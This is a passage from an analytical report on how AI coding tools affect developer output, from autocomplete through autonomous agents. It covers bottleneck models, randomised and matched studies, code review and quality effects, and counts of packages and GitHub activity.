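| Projects | 43% | 59% |
| Releases | 100% | No limit |

By this calculation, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9%, the same as a 20% gain in pull requests. Autocomplete more than tripled its users' lines of code, which the formula predicts would also raise releases by about 9%. This implies that autocomplete had already produced nearly all the extra releases that faster typing can.

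Autocomplete's gains have to pass through all five layers above the first, while autonomous agents' gains in pull requests have only two layers left to pass through. In the model, each generation of tools improves on the last by entering at higher layers as well as by speeding up the same stage. Entering at a higher layer can increase releases even if the new tool is no better at writing a line of code.

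Demirer and colleagues checked this by treating both kinds of agent as if, like autocomplete, they directly affected only lines of code. For interactive agents, the formula then predicted only about a third of the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests. For autonomous agents, it predicted the gain in commits well but greatly underestimated the gain in pull requests. The researchers take these shortfalls as a sign that agents work directly at higher layers, which fits what the tools do. But they fitted the formula to autocomplete alone, so the shortfalls could also mean that the fitted values don't apply to later tools.

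### When the human share falls

The prediction changes if AI tools take over more stages of the process, rather than only improving at the ones they already do. If we assume for simplicity that AI steps take negligible time, then by Amdahl's law, output relative to its level before AI is 1 divided by the share of the original work that people still do.

If people do 50% of the work, output is twice the original. If their share then falls by ten percentage points a year, output rises to 2.5 times the original at 40%, 3.3 times at 30%, 5 times at 20% and 10 times at 10%. Each step removes the same amount of human work, but the first raises output by only a quarter, while the fourth doubles it. In the fifth year, people do none of the work, so human work no longer limits output.

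This series is exactly the hyperbola from the definitions of growth, with T set to five years. The human share could fall along other paths, however:

| How the human share falls from 50% | Output in year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Growth each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By ten points a year | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | 25%, 33%, 50%, 100% |
| By a fifth of what is left each year | 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 25% throughout |
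| By ten points, then five, then 2.5 and so on | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 25%, 14%, 8%, 4% |

These paths are indistinguishable after one year. Only the middle one produces the smooth exponential growth that people infer from the list of tool launches, and it requires the work left to people to shrink by a constant percentage every year. If some of that work resists automation, output levels off even though the tools keep taking over more of the work. In the last row, people always keep 30% of the work, so output never passes 3.3 times its original level.

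The same bottleneck can therefore mean little change in output now and a steep rise later. While people do half the work, making the agents 100 times as fast as a person instead of 50 times would raise output by only 1%. Removing a human stage would raise output much more, and the increase would be larger when fewer human stages are left.

In a real process, output would not become infinite in year five, because AI steps take some time. If agents work 50 times as fast as people, output on the path that loses ten points a year reaches 8.5 times the original in year four and 50 times in year five. That puts it about two years ahead of where the previous year's growth rate would have taken it. This would be a very small discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, even though output would have grown almost sixfold in a year. Other factors, such as computing power, would then limit output.

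Much of the disagreement about AI and economic growth concerns how quickly the last human tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes, but only around 2060, once machines have taken over the last tasks that limit output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks.

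Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects mainly to Jones's timing. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. The weak-link formula can't settle this disagreement, since it takes the pace of automation as given. Jones and Tonetti do generate that pace within their model, but they calibrate it to past machines. If AI spreads across tasks differently, their dates could be wrong by decades even if they are right about the bottlenecks.

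### How firm is the elasticity?

The low cap in the production model depends heavily on σ. With an upstream share of 0.5, an unlimited gain at one layer raises the next layer's output by 26% if σ is 0.25, 100% if it is 0.5 and 700% if it is 0.75, while there is no cap if σ is 1.

The estimate of 0.25 for σ isn't precise enough to rely on heavily. Demirer and colleagues chose σ and θ to match five measured effects of autocomplete, one for each layer above lines of code, and assumed that both values were the same at every layer. No values can match all five effects, because the gain must shrink at each layer in the formula, but the measured gain was slightly larger for projects than for pull requests. The best fit misses the measured levels by about 4% on average. A σ of 0.5 with a θ of 0.55 misses them by about 6%, which is worse but still plausible. With those values, an unlimited gain at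 one layer would more than double output at the next, instead of raising it by 59%. Extra lines of code do very little for releases with either set of values, so that conclusion is safer than the estimate of 0.25. The researchers call the model "highly stylized" and its results suggestive.

The elasticity may also rise over time, so a short-run bottleneck is an unreliable guide to the long run. The autocomplete estimates cover the first 30 weeks after adoption, when most teams still review and ship code as they did before. Over a longer period, a team short of reviewers has reason to write better automatic tests or split its software into parts that need less checking. Jones and Tonetti similarly point out that in a whole economy, once firms can change which tasks they automate, the elasticity between capital and labour no longer equals σ, the elasticity between tasks.

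### Moving effort to the scarce stage

Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the later layers fixed because the full problem, in which developers rearrange their time, has no simple solution. But a developer who saves four hours of typing can spend them on reviewing. Applying Amdahl's law means assuming that she does, so output can double, whereas in the model's worked example it can rise by only 26%.

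METR (2026) uses a formula for researchers who divide their time between coding and other work, and who do so as well as possible both before and after AI arrives:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the factor by which a researcher's output rises, β is the share of her time that coding took before AI, and g is how many times faster she now codes. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The table compares the results when coding originally took half of her time.

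| Assumption | Coding 2.8 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort stays where it was, σ = 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Effort moves freely, σ = 0.25 | 1.52 | 2.52 |
| Effort moves freely, σ close to 0 | 1.47 | 2.00 |

At an elasticity of 0.25, the cap on output exactly doubles if the researcher can shift her effort between tasks. Once coding takes no time, she can spend the other half of her day on the scarce work and do twice as much of it. The scarce work still limits output, but much less severely.

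If people can move their time between tasks, the elasticity matters less for some questions. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* starts from an observed rise in code instead of an assumed gain in speed. If researchers produce eight times as much code, the formula gives a 2.83-fold rise in their output, and this varies by no more than 3% for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. If coding and other work are complements, researchers must have moved time away from coding, so each hour of coding must produce more than eight times as much code as before. But the extra code also adds less to their output, and the two effects nearly cancel.

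Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 lies outside that range. With it, the same formula gives about 2.5-fold, still not far off, but coding would have to be some 270 times as fast per hour, which is hard to believe. Either an imbalance slows research less than the software model implies, or much of the extra code has little value, or researchers don't move their time as freely as the formula assumes.

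Cunningham (2025) suggests testing this by recording how people divide their time before and after they adopt AI. Suppose coding takes half of a developer's time and a tool makes it four times as fast. If she needs code and other work in fixed proportions, coding falls to 20% of her time. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 it falls to 26%, at 1 it stays at 50%, and at 2 it rises to 80%, because she takes on so much more coding. Researchers could therefore use time records from many developers to test the estimate directly, without counting lines or commits.

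How easily developers can shift effort from writing code to later stages probably depends on the organisation. Someone working alone can switch from writing to testing right away. In a large company, the people who write most of the code may not have the experience or authority to approve it, and training a reviewer takes time. If developers in Demirer and colleagues' sample had already shifted some effort to later stages, the gains measured at those stages would include the benefit of that shift, and the underlying elasticity or upstream share would be even lower than the researchers estimated.

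Another limit is that effort can move only to stages that people perform. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic. She said that writing code, writing tests and restructuring old code rarely slow her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security now do instead. She also mentioned continuous integration, the systems that automatically build and test each change, which come under strain as teams produce more code. A company can relieve that strain by buying more computers, so this bottleneck should be easier to remove than a shortage of experienced reviewers. Her account fits the model's prediction that the bottleneck moves, though it comes from one team at a company that sells coding tools.

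### Review by AI, and new stages of work

The model's weakest assumption is that a human will always review the work. If better AI produces work that needs half as much checking, the same reviewers can approve twice as much. If AI takes over the checking, human reviewers no longer limit output at that layer.

This could happen before AI becomes better than people at review. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory paper that Demirer also co-wrote, shows that the cheapest arrangement can give AI a step that people do better. Suppose AI saves a worker time on the first and last steps of a three-step job. She could do the middle step herself in five minutes, while prompting and correcting AI would take her eight. If stopping the agent, checking its work so far and restarting it would take her another ten minutes, she saves time by letting it do all three steps. On another team, where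 AI often fails at the surrounding steps, a person might still do the middle one.

Firms may therefore automate several human stages at about the same time. As AI improves at the steps before and after review, it becomes cheaper for a firm to leave review to AI too, even if AI hasn't improved at review itself. The human share of the work could then barely change for a while before falling quickly, which would make output rise more abruptly than in the ten-points-a-year example. Undetected errors are costly, so some managers and regulators would still insist on a human check, which would limit this effect.

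Teams can also merge AI code without review, an option the model excludes by giving such code no value. If they did, releases would rise at once, but some of the gain might disappear later, when developers have to fix the faults. A count of releases could therefore overstate the gain for months.

Adding new human stages can also slow the rise in output. If companies respond to a large increase in AI-written code by requiring a security audit before every release, that audit becomes another bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti note that when tasks are complements, adding new ones can easily reduce output. They leave new tasks out of their model and treat inventions as better ways of doing old tasks. This makes the mathematics easier but excludes the possibility that new tasks reduce output.

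By Amdahl's law, adding a human stage reduces output more when people do less of the other work. Suppose a new human audit takes a tenth of the time the whole job took before AI, and the AI's own time is negligible. If people still do half of the original work, the audit lowers output from 2 times the original to 1.7 times, a loss of 17%. If they do a fifth of it, output falls from 5 times the original to 3.3 times, a loss of 33%. If they do none of it, the audit caps output at ten times the original, whereas without the audit human time would not limit output at all.

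## What each generation of tools did to developers' work

Each generation of AI coding tools has raised the amount of code its users write, but most studies find a much smaller rise in finished software. These studies test whether software output follows capability for individual developers or teams. Their estimates range from a 19% slowdown to gains of several hundred percent. The studies measure different stages of the work, and nobody can observe what the same developers would have produced without AI.

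### Separating a tool's effect from the background trend

Suppose a developer opened 10 pull requests a month before she adopted an agent and 15 a month afterwards. If similar developers without the agent went from 10 to 12 over the same period, some of her 50% rise would have happened anyway. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives a 25% gain from the tool. Nearly all the studies below make some version of this comparison, but they choose the comparison group in different ways.

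In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use the tool, or on which tasks. This spreads skill, enthusiasm and workload about evenly across the two groups. The main threat is that people won't accept the random assignment. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, they stay out of the trial and the measured effect is too small.

Other researchers study developers who chose when to start using AI. In a staggered design, they compare each adopter's change in output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Each developer serves as her own baseline, so the comparison is not biased if adopters were always more productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found such a difference at one company, where early adopters had been opening far more pull requests than their colleagues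 before they used the tools. The design assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. A developer who takes up an agent in the same month that her workload rises violates that assumption.

In a matched study, researchers pair each adopter of a coding agent with a non-adopter who has a similar record of activity. The record doesn't show what either developer was about to work on, so if someone installs an agent because a big project starts tomorrow, the study will overestimate the agent's effect. Non-adopters may also use AI without leaving a trace, which leads the study to underestimate the effect.

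### Trials of autocomplete and early agents

The first famous productivity figure came from GitHub's own researchers, who had 95 developers build a small web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 55% faster. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) found that this result, from a single two-hour exercise, became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covered. A short, self-contained program written from scratch is probably close to the best case for autocomplete.

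Later trials took place in ordinary workplaces. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on three field experiments that gave a random selection of 4,867 developers access to an autocomplete assistant. Across the three experiments combined, developers with access completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. Results varied between the experiments, and the researchers warned of considerable statistical uncertainty.

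METR's 2025 trial gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Most chose the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that they had expected to be 24% faster and still believed afterwards that AI had sped them up by 20%. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is good evidence against a large speed-up in that setting but much weaker evidence of a large slowdown. eWeek's *Surprise* quotes the researchers' caution that later models might well speed up developers in the same setting.

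These results are compatible because the field experiments counted tasks completed by a broad range of employees, while METR timed experts working in code they already knew, where a tool helps least. METR's developers misjudged the effect on their own speed by nearly 40 percentage points, which is a reason to give little weight to surveys in which developers estimate their own gains.

### Why METR had to change its design

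METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut these ten developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits it estimated a cut of 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

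METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

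Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Across all ten, it would save 31%. If she withholds those three from the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

Agents also made working time harder to record, because developers often did something else while an agent worked, and some ran several agents at once. METR thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. It is considering shorter, more intensive and perhaps better-paid experiments, and a return to fixed tasks. It could also assign whole developers to work with or without AI, which would stop people from withholding individual tasks but give them more reason to refuse to take part. Such trials may get harder to run as the tools improve, because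 the people who benefit most will be the least willing to give them up.

### Three generations on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem of refusals by using existing records of more than 100,000 developers' work. They dated each developer's adoption from Copilot subscriptions and usage data, from a settings file that Claude Code reads, or from the first pull request by an autonomous agent. They matched each adopter with a developer who had a similar record over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier.

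Because the controls come from a year earlier, far fewer of them could have been using the same tools undetected. But anything else that made activity grow faster in the later year also counts as an effect of the tool.

The researchers therefore ran placebo tests, applying the same method to two products without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, or began using Docker, a system for packaging software, also had a burst of activity, but it faded within weeks. Commits settled about 23% above the baseline for Docker and 14% above it for GitHub Pro, which the researchers count as no lasting effect. For interactive agents, commits settled 109% above the baseline, so the tendency to adopt tools at busy times probably explains little of the increase. It could explain a larger share of autocomplete's 36% effect. Allowing for a bias as large as GitHub Pro's would leave about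 20%, a little below the result of the field experiments.

The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as percentage increases.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
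| Projects | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | no estimate | 30 |

This study's best-known results are cumulative. Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with all three generations, but releases rose by only 30%. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Because the gains shrank from lines of code to releases, the researchers modeled production with human bottlenecks. The 30% includes nothing for autonomous agents because they can't release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

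The cumulative figures are sums of separate estimates, and no group of developers went through all three steps. The autocomplete users subscribed in 2022, and the agent users adopted agents in 2025. If the agent users already had autocomplete, the gains should multiply rather than add, and the combined rise in commits would be 230%. If the tools partly do the same work, the true figure is below 180%.

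The averages also overstate the effect on total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who make most of the commits. Weighting each group by its share of commits gives gains of roughly 23% for autocomplete, 70% for interactive agents and 11% for autonomous agents. On this rough calculation, the three generations together doubled total commits, while the unweighted averages imply that they nearly tripled them.

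The release figures are less certain than the others. Their margins of error are about ±8 percentage points for autocomplete and ±5 for interactive agents. Claude Code users released 29% more, but the estimated changes for GitHub's interactive agent and Codex were close to zero. The researchers also had to exclude everyone without a release in the weeks before adoption. This left out most developers, including any whom AI helped publish something for the first time.

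Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar pattern in work records from more than 700 software firms. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after firms introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which teams completed planned tasks and major features did not change significantly. Completed tasks are a different measure from the releases in the headline. The gains in code volume are much smaller than on GitHub, perhaps because they average over whole firms, including employees who rarely use agents.

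### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues followed 802 developers for 28 months at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited access to AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect.

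Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. After removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. The rest may include responses to the target or indirect effects of AI on the whole company. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods wrongly attribute much of the growth in early 2026 to changes that affected everyone.

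The developers don't seem to have met the target by gaming it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting up work would have made pull requests smaller. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers had no measure of the additional code's value.

Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then climbed to 1.55 times the baseline after six months and 1.99 times after nine. The later increase could be because developers learned to use the tools or because the tools got better, and the two studies support different explanations.

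He and colleagues emphasise accumulated use, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of better models. When they tested for the effect of an imaginary model launch in August 2025, the estimated effect was as large as those of real launches. Their estimates also suggest that accumulated use doesn't fully explain the growth in pull requests. In their baseline model, a developer's pull requests rise by about 3% when her accumulated total of AI-written lines doubles. At that rate, the growth in pull requests between the sixth and ninth months would have required a more than 400-fold increase in accumulated lines.

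Demirer and colleagues found that, among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits declined and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's newest models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. They favour better models as the explanation for the rise. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed essentially the same during the study, saw no such rise. The timing suggests that better models played a role, but the Claude Code users were also gaining experience throughout, so the comparison can't rule out learning.

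If Opus 4.5 did cause the rise, a model slightly behind the trend on METR's chart had an unusually large effect on how much people produced with it, as the threshold argument predicts. This one case is weak evidence, though, because it involves a small group of enthusiasts and commits rather than finished software.

Developers' output rose far less than their use of the tools. Monthly Claude Code spending per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

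### When agents are not a team's first AI tool

The effects of successive generations of tools can be added together only if each generation still helps developers who already use the previous one. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) tested this on open-source repositories, treating the first agent-generated pull request as the date a repository adopted agents. In 401 repositories with no sign of earlier AI tools, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In 117 repositories that had already used AI code editors such as Cursor, commits rose by only 3% and lines added fell by 6%.

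The second group rose briefly, then fell behind its controls, with about 35% fewer commits by the sixth month. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI assistance has diminishing returns. If that is right, the effects of the three generations overlap, and the cumulative figures from GitHub are too high.

The repositories with earlier AI use were also much more popular and received more pull requests, so they may have been harder to speed up with any tool. He and colleagues found something similar inside their company, where AI adoption raised pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The 3% estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%, so the true effect could be a useful gain.

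Both groups include only repositories with at least ten pull requests from agents, which leaves out teams that tried an agent and gave up. The estimates therefore apply to teams that found agents worth keeping, and could be too high for teams in general.

The study counted a repository as having used AI earlier if it contained settings files for AI editors, and many of those editors already included interactive agents. The contrast may therefore reflect the addition of autonomous agents to interactive ones more than the step from autocomplete to agents. It is still possible that interactive agents were a large advance and that autonomous agents have so far added little for teams that already had interactive ones.

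### What happened to review and code quality

At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The company relieved its bottleneck mostly by bypassing human reviewers, so the number of pull requests became a less reliable measure of checked work.

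The firms in the Harvard study responded differently. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka daha fazla kod üretiyor ancak yazılım geliştirme sürecini hızlandırmıyor* adds that the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%, so firms were already moving some effort to review, where capacity was scarce.

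*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Some of these came from project owners who have nobody to ask, but contributors with little stake in a project also got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Less review doesn't seem to have caused an immediate collapse in quality. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people and found that the agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs. However, the agents may have had easier work, because developers mostly gave them repetitive, well-defined tasks.

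The findings on maintainability are less favourable. Agarwal and colleagues found that after projects adopted agents, warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%. Complexity rose even in repositories that gained almost no speed. The size of the increase is uncertain because some repositories had already begun to diverge from their controls before adoption. But an earlier study of Cursor, which Malo and colleagues summarise, also found a temporary gain in speed and a lasting rise in complexity.

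These findings are compatible, because code can work today and still be hard to change next year. If complexity slows later work, studies that follow developers for 30 weeks will overstate the lasting gain. Some problems may already be appearing after release. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that greater use of AI was associated with more frequent rollbacks and repairs of released software in a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers by DORA, a research group at Google.

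The same article describes two less obvious drawbacks. In the analytics company Multitudes' data on more than 500 developers, merged pull requests rose by 27%, but commits outside normal working hours rose by 20%, so part of the gain in output may be unpaid overtime. In a trial at Anthropic, engineers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar software library were not significantly faster, and scored 17% lower on a quiz about it afterwards. The gap was largest on debugging, a skill developers need to check what agents write.

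### Can three generations reveal a curve?

The effects do not grow steadily from one generation to the next. The three generations separately raised commits by 36%, 109% and 34%, so the middle one added the most. For pull requests, autonomous agents added slightly more than interactive ones. The cumulative figures rise at every step, as they would for any series of useful tools, however uneven their individual effects.

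The cumulative figures can be converted to annual growth rates using the dates Demirer and colleagues give for the three generations: June 2022, February 2025 and May 2025. With the rounded figures of 40%, 140% and 180%, commits grew by 22% a year between the first two dates and by 85% a year between the last two. With the unrounded estimates, the rates are 25% and 68%. These rates are too sensitive to rounding to establish whether growth was accelerating, and for releases there are only two data points.

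A generation isn't a fixed unit of progress either. Claude Code's effect on commits was 140% in weeks 11 to 20 after adoption and 199% in weeks 21 to 30, although the category of tool stayed the same. Developers also adopted different products at different times. To find the shape of the curve, researchers would need to follow the same developers for several years, record which model they used each month, and measure the same late stage of production throughout.

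Even a precise estimate for one developer would not give the growth rate of total software output. Suppose that agents and autocomplete together give each user a one-time 30% increase in releases. If every developer adopted them overnight in an industry whose releases had been growing by 15% a year, output would jump by just under two years' worth of growth. If adoption spread evenly over three years, it would add about 9% a year to growth, which would then return to its old rate. Growth would continue at the faster pace only if newer tools added another 30% every three years, and none of these studies tracks releases for long enough to tell whether they do.

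## Whether more software is being made and used

If AI tools raise the output of many developers, the total amount of new software should rise too. Until early 2025, public counts showed little sign of this. Since then, counts of packages, code pushes and apps have mostly grown faster, some much faster. But the new apps in app stores get no more use in total than the smaller number that developers published before.

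### Two searches for a flood of software

In September 2025, Judge (2025), a sceptical programmer, looked for the extra software that should exist if developers had become as productive as many of them claimed. *Where's the Shovelware?* argues that there should be a flood of shovelware, the industry's name for low-quality software produced in bulk. OSnews' *Vibecoding* quotes him as expecting "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", an online shop for computer games. This is an easy test to pass, since even worthless software would count.

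Judge counted new releases in Apple's App Store, Google's Play Store and Steam, as well as new GitHub repositories and domain registrations. He described the charts as "flat at best" and concluded that nobody was shipping more than before. He had also timed his own work with and without AI. The tools seemed to slow him down by a median of 21%, but he estimated that he would need four more months of data just to tell whether they slowed him down or sped him up.

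Searls (2025) replied in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025. Coding agents had barely arrived by then, so Judge was mostly testing autocomplete and chat assistants. His charts are good evidence against the tenfold gains that some enthusiasts claimed, but even for these tools they could hardly have shown an effect of the size that Demirer and colleagues measured. If half of all developers had adopted autocomplete and released 10% more software as a result, the total would have risen by only 5% over almost three years.

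Searls also argued that a few skilled developers can gain a lot from the tools while total output barely changes, so a flood of new software is the wrong test of whether they work. He had just built a small program with about three hours of attention. By hand it would have taken him weeks, so he would never have started. He also described a team with unlimited access to Anthropic's models where no developer had used them at any point in August. This is a fair defence of the tools, but it doesn't help forecast total output, which depends on how many people use them.

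In March 2026, Gallagher and Dimmendaal examined newer data in *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026). The data came from PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages (bundles of reusable code). The number of new packages a month did not clearly change after ChatGPT launched, apart from a few spikes that they attributed to spam and malware. They also counted how often each of the 1,500 most downloaded packages published a new version. The median was five releases a year before 2022, six in 2022, and five again in 2025.

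Packages that first appeared after ChatGPT reached a median of 35 releases a year in 2023, and the AI-related packages among them reached about 55. Gallagher and Dimmendaal suggest that people who build AI tools may be better at using them, or that investors' money may be paying for more developers and longer hours. Based on their experience at the AI company Answer.AI, they doubt that skill explains most of the difference, but the data can't separate the two effects.

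Their way of choosing packages may have exaggerated the contrast. They picked packages by downloads in the last month of 2025, so one that first appeared in 2024 had to become very popular in under two years to qualify, while one from 2017 had eight years. Packages that succeed that quickly probably get frequent updates anyway. Their main result could instead hide a speedup, because a median doesn't change if only a minority of projects speed up, and a mature library may not need more releases even if its developers work faster. The release counts also end in 2025, only weeks after the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, which coincided with a sharp rise in commits among early Claude Code users.

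### Telling a bend from a jump

It is hard to date a change of slope by looking at a chart. Malo and colleagues used segmented regression, which fits a straight line to a series but lets the line jump and bend at dates that the analyst chooses. With one such date T, the formula is

ln y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D

Here y is the monthly count, t is the time in years, and D is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The line before T has starting point a and slope b, c is the size of any jump at T, and d is the change in slope. Because the formula uses the logarithm of y, a straight line means exponential growth. If b is 0.14, c is 0 and d is 0.45, growth rises from 15% to 80% a year without a jump in the count. With the same b, if c is 0.69 and d is 0, the count doubles at T and then keeps growing at 15% a year.

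Malo and colleagues applied their model to new packages in four registries, allowing for changes in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, and in February 2025, when coding agents arrived. They tried to screen out junk, for example by counting a Python package only if it had a second release within 90 days. The table converts their results for the February 2025 change into percentages and multiples.

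| Registry | Language | Yearly growth factor multiplied by | Jump in February 2025 | Best-fitting date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyPI | Python | 1.2 | +11% | August 2024 |
| Packagist | PHP | 1.7 | −9% | August 2025 |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 2.3 | −13% | May 2025 |
| crates.io | Rust | 3.3 | −24% | August 2025 |

(A multiplier of 1.2 means that a series on course to grow by 10% in a year would grow by 32% instead.)

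Growth in new packages sped up at all four registries, but from very different starting points. New Python packages grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT, 1% a year between ChatGPT and the agents, and 23% a year after that. The acceleration only restored Python's old pace, which may be why nothing stood out on Gallagher and Dimmendaal's chart. Growth in new Rust packages slowed from 39% a year to 19%, then rose to 123%. But at those average rates, the number of new Rust packages had already more than doubled in the four years before the acceleration, so this series passes Christiano's test for gradual growth, which requires a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling.

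The estimated jumps are negative in three of the four registries, probably because growth accelerated some months after February 2025. The fitted line has to bend in February, so it can match the later points only by starting too low. For new Rust packages, the fit shows a drop of a quarter in February followed by a steep climb.

A sudden jump at a later date would produce the same pattern. If a flat series doubled overnight in December 2025 and stayed at its new level until September 2026, a line fitted from February 2025 onwards would start 14% too low and rise by 87% a year, much like the results for PHP and Ruby. The negative figures are therefore good evidence against a jump in February 2025 but not against a later one. The other measures with monthly or quarterly detail are more useful for detecting a later jump, and they mostly show a climb over many months.

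The best-fitting dates are also uncertain. Malo and colleagues tried every month from August 2024 to August 2025, and three of the four best dates fall at one end of that range, so a date outside it might fit better. The date for Python is six months before Claude Code was publicly released. If agents caused all four accelerations, they did so at different times in different communities. That is possible, but the regression can't show it.

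### Activity on GitHub

Among broad measures, pushes (uploads of developers' commits to a shared repository) have accelerated the most. Malo and colleagues report that public pushes on GitHub were 80% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with earlier average growth of 15% a year. Pushes therefore grew as much in one year as they would have in about 4.2 years at the old rate, which is a large change of slope but well short of a ten-year discontinuity.

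Growth occurred in 99% of the 184 economies in the data, and part of the rise came from new users. GitHub gained 13.7 million accounts in that quarter, up from an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), counted more than 180 million developers, over 36 million of whom had joined in the past year, so the number of accounts had grown by about 25%. If it was still growing at that rate in early 2026, pushes per account rose by about 44%. Many accounts are inactive, so this is only a rough guide to how much busier the average developer became.

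Most of the acceleration seems to have come after that report, which GitHub published in October 2025. It showed commits growing by 25% and merged pull requests by either 23% or 29%, depending on the passage. These rates are above 15% but far below 80%, although they describe different units. In GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update*, pushes and pull requests from developers in one economy to public repositories in another grew by 16% in a single quarter, which would compound to 81% in a year. The only faster quarter since 2020 was the second quarter of that year, at 21%, when the pandemic was keeping people at home. A burst in one quarter can therefore happen without AI, but the rise over the whole year to early 2026 is harder to explain without it.

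Levels of activity are much less reliable than growth rates. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, counts close to 5 billion GitHub commits in 2025, while GitHub's own report counts nearly 1 billion, so the two evidently cover different things. WIPO finds steady growth of about 19% a year since 2019, but annual totals that stop in 2025 would miss most of an acceleration that began that winter.

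Demirer and colleagues compared monthly merged pull requests and new public repositories with their trends before 2025. Both rose above trend around the start of that year, pull requests by more than repositories. This matches the pattern among individual developers, whose gains shrink at later stages of the work. But the researchers extended the old trends as straight lines on a linear scale, so the size of the gap on their charts is less informative than the change in the percentage growth of pushes.

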